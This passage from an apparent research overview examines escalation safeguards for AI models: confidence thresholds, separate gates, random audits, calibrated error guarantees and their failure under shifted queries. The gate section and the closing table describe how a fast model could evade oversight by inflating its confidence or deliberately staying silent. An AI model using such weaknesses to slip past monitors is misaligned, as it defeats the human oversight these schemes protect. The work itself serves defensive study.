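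That loophole reflects a more general weakness. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes a world where safeguards prevent any large, sudden change, but things still get worse through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. Each step would pass a rule based on the stakes of a single query.

A milder approach keeps the confidence score but sets the threshold by how serious each kind of mistake is. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) does this for legal cases, with separate thresholds for findings of a violation and findings of no violation. By Chow's rule, if a wrong finding of no violation is weighted 100 times as heavily as a human review, the system should decide alone only when its confidence is at least 99%. If a wrong finding of a violation is weighted 20 times as heavily, 95% is enough. The paper adds that human review has its own risks. Even a 99%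 threshold also lets through a wrong answer with a score of 99.9%, which a mandatory rule would still escalate.

The operator can raise the rate of random checks for queries that matter but do not justify mandatory escalation. Suppose the overseer checks 500 of 5,000 kept medical queries and 500 of the other 85,000 kept queries. Each medical error it finds then represents 10 errors, and each other error represents 170. If it finds two medical errors and four others, the estimated total is 20 + 680 = 700 errors. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the operator sets the rates in advance and the overseer samples randomly within each group.

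### A separate gate

A separately trained gate can correct some of the fast model's misjudgements, and it decides in the fast model's place whether to keep a query. But if the gate relies mainly on the fast model's stated confidence, the fast model can still keep a query by reporting 99%. A gate that reads only the query and the answer avoids this problem, but it cannot use the activations, which Wu and colleagues found to be the best guide on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

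An operator can use one gate that reads the fast model's internal state and another that reads only the text, and escalate a query if either gate flags it. The internal state can then add escalations but cannot cancel those of the text gate. If each gate escalates 7% of queries, together they escalate between 7% and 14%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. A sufficiently persuasive wrong answer from the fast model can still mislead the text gate.

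Training a gate also requires examples of mistakes. An ordinary escalation log has none from kept queries, so a gate trained on it can miss the same mistakes as the old gate. At 1,000 random checks a day, the hypothetical service would collect about 270 errors a month. That may be enough to fit a simple model with a few inputs, but it is very little for training a large network.

Comparing a gate with random escalation of the same number of cases shows whether the gate selects cases well. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a gate that largely failed this test. Its fast model, CLM, judges the quality of other models' answers and passes cases to a stronger judge when its calibrated confidence is low. The researchers set the threshold so that the combined system retained at least 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy on the calibration data. With that threshold, the gate escalated between 92% and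 100% of cases, and escalating the same number at random gave similar accuracy. The system stayed close to the stronger judge's accuracy mainly because the stronger judge decided nearly every case.

Escalation cannot fix a mistake that the overseer would repeat, however accurate the gate is. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the fast judge, JEV, made 75 errors on the JudgeBench benchmark. GPT-6, a possible overseer, made 15 of the same errors, so escalating to it could correct at most 60. To account for this, *JEV-as-a-Judge* sets the escalation threshold by running both models on a small labelled sample of the operator's own queries and counting where the combined system does better or worse than the stronger model alone.

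### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator can set the confidence threshold with a safety margin, so that a lucky test sample is unlikely to make it too loose. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges first. If it is not confident enough, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if needed, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the system abstains.

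For a single model, the method works as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of queries with human answers. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very strict threshold and count the kept answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have at least a probability of $\delta$.
4. If the limit is no higher than the target $\alpha$, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

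Suppose 300 calibration answers clear a threshold, the target error rate is 10%, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If 20 of those answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 6.7% and its upper limit is about 8.9%, so the threshold passes. If 24 are wrong, the observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so the threshold fails.

If future queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the chosen threshold $\hat{t}$ satisfies

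$$\Pr[h(x) \ne y \mid s(x) \ge \hat{t}\,] \le \alpha$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a chain of models, each one gets an equal share of $\delta$, and the researchers calibrate it only on the queries that earlier models passed on. The error rate of the whole chain is a weighted average of the models' rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

They tested the method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The table shows coverage and how often the test results met the target, which was 90% agreement with people for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

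| Method | Coverage, summaries | Target met, summaries | Coverage, chatbots | Target met, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, assuming its confidence is accurate | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three models, with the safety margin | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without a safety margin, the threshold missed the target about half the time. The chain with the margin met it in about 91% of splits, as the theory predicts for $\delta = 0.1$, with similar coverage. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the chain's judgements on the chatbot data. But the chain abstained on 37% to 44% of cases, and in an escalation scheme a person would still have to judge those.

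Any confidence score that roughly tracks the error rate can support the guarantee, but a poor one leaves few queries above the threshold. Jung and colleagues improved the score by giving the model examples of five different people's preferences and averaging its five predictions. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaced this score with a separately trained confidence estimator and met the target more reliably on all four datasets.

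Certifying a very low error rate requires many labels. Even with no errors among 500 kept answers, the upper limit on the error rate at $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.46%. The hypothetical service has an error rate of 0.89% on kept queries. To certify that this rate is below 1%, it would need about 13,000 labelled answers, which would take two weeks of random checks to collect.

The way a method searches for its threshold also affects whether it keeps its promised error rate. An earlier method, LEC, examined every possible threshold and chose the loosest one whose calibration results met its condition. The error rate among kept answers can fall and rise again as the threshold loosens, so this search can pick a threshold that met the condition by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an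 exact example in which LEC exceeds its promised error rate even though all the queries come from one distribution. Jung's method avoids this problem by stopping at the first threshold that fails.

The repair by Wang and colleagues starts from a strict threshold already shown to be safe on separate data, and limits how far the search can go beyond it. Suppose that threshold keeps 40% of queries with a 5% error rate, and the target is 10%. With 1,000 calibration queries, one version of their formula lets the search add at most 20 more, a small gain in coverage. In experiments, they also found the method conservative when the safety margin was small. Their guarantee is weaker than Jung's because it averages over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from any one set may still have an error rate above the target.

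### When future queries differ from the calibration set

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration set resembles future queries. Some mismatches do little damage. Jung's group calibrated their thresholds on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met each target in more than 90% of splits, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applied thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual answers to another, and error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets.

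In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried harder changes to the test data, including new subjects, different mixes of categories and reworded answer options. They ran 27 tests per model, using nine changed test sets and three training runs, with a 10% target for errors on kept queries. They compared the model's highest answer probability with a learned score that also used its lead over the second choice and the number of options. They set the thresholds with a procedure similar to Jung's.

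| Score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B, target missed | Qwen3-0.6B, coverage | Qwen3-4B, target missed | Qwen3-4B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35.0% | 2 of 27 | 52.0% |

For the bottom row, the researchers set one threshold on familiar data and another on two practice shifts, then applied the stricter one to every query. They noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The improvement from the learned score is more convincing for the smaller model than for the larger one, where it amounts to only two tests. The 27 tests also share questions, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would.

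No threshold could prevent some failures. On two test sets with many categories, even the small model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the right option from questions, leaving only wrong answers, their full system still answered about 60% of them. With a stricter target of 5%, it could rarely certify any threshold and answered almost nothing. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not represent.

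A guarantee can hold as queries change if the system keeps receiving feedback. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that allows at most 5% of its chatbot's released answers to fail a set of automatic medical checks. Each possible threshold for releasing answers has a running score that starts at 1. With one choice of settings, every right answer the threshold would release multiplies the score by 1.025 and every wrong one by 0.525, so one error cancels about 26 right answers. If a threshold's true error rate is 5% or more, its score is unlikely ever to grow large. The system therefore uses the loosest threshold whose score has passed a high preset level.

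The result holds at every moment, with an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers, but only if the queries do not drift too quickly. Of the ten methods that Khosravi and Huo compared directly, only theirs both met its error limit and kept releasing answers in every setting. The method needs an automatic verdict on each answer, which an escalation scheme lacks for the queries it does not escalate. It covers only the errors that the automatic checks can detect.

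*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) fits the feedback in an escalation scheme better, because its auditor learns whether an answer was wrong only by auditing it. It aims to keep the rate of unaudited errors below a target with as few audits as possible. The guarantee holds wherever the queries come from, even if errors adapt to past audits, but the rate may exceed the target by a small amount that vanishes over a long run. Like random checks, the method controls an average, so it does not rule out a single disastrous mistake.

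### Which safeguard covers which failure

The safeguards work best together, because random checks can measure the errors that the others miss, and mandatory escalation covers known dangers that random checks would probably find too late. Even together, they are still weakest against rare, irreversible mistakes of a kind nobody thought to put on the mandatory list.

| Safeguard | Honest error | Changed queries | Inputs chosen to mislead | Deliberate silence |
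|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Measure the error rate | Reveal large changes quickly | Find repeated attacks, but rarely a single one | Find frequent cases if the draw is unpredictable |
| Asking where predictors disagree | Finds errors they do not share | Works if one predictor is right about the new queries | Works if one predictor resists the attack | Works if one predictor is honest and the operator can see its answers |
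| Mandatory escalation by stakes | Covers every listed kind of query | Misses new dangers until someone lists them | Works if the attacker cannot disguise the stakes | Works if the fast model does not judge the stakes |
| Separate gate | Catches some of the fast model's misjudgements | Helps only if its signals carry over | Makes attacks harder but not impossible | Works if the fast model cannot mislead it |
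| Threshold from a fixed calibration set | Limits the average error rate | Needs new calibration data | Gives no guarantee | Gives no guarantee if the model behaves differently during calibration |
| Audits that adapt to past results | Limit the average error rate | Keep the limit over a long run | Keep the average low, but may miss a single attack | Keep the average low, but may miss a few cases |
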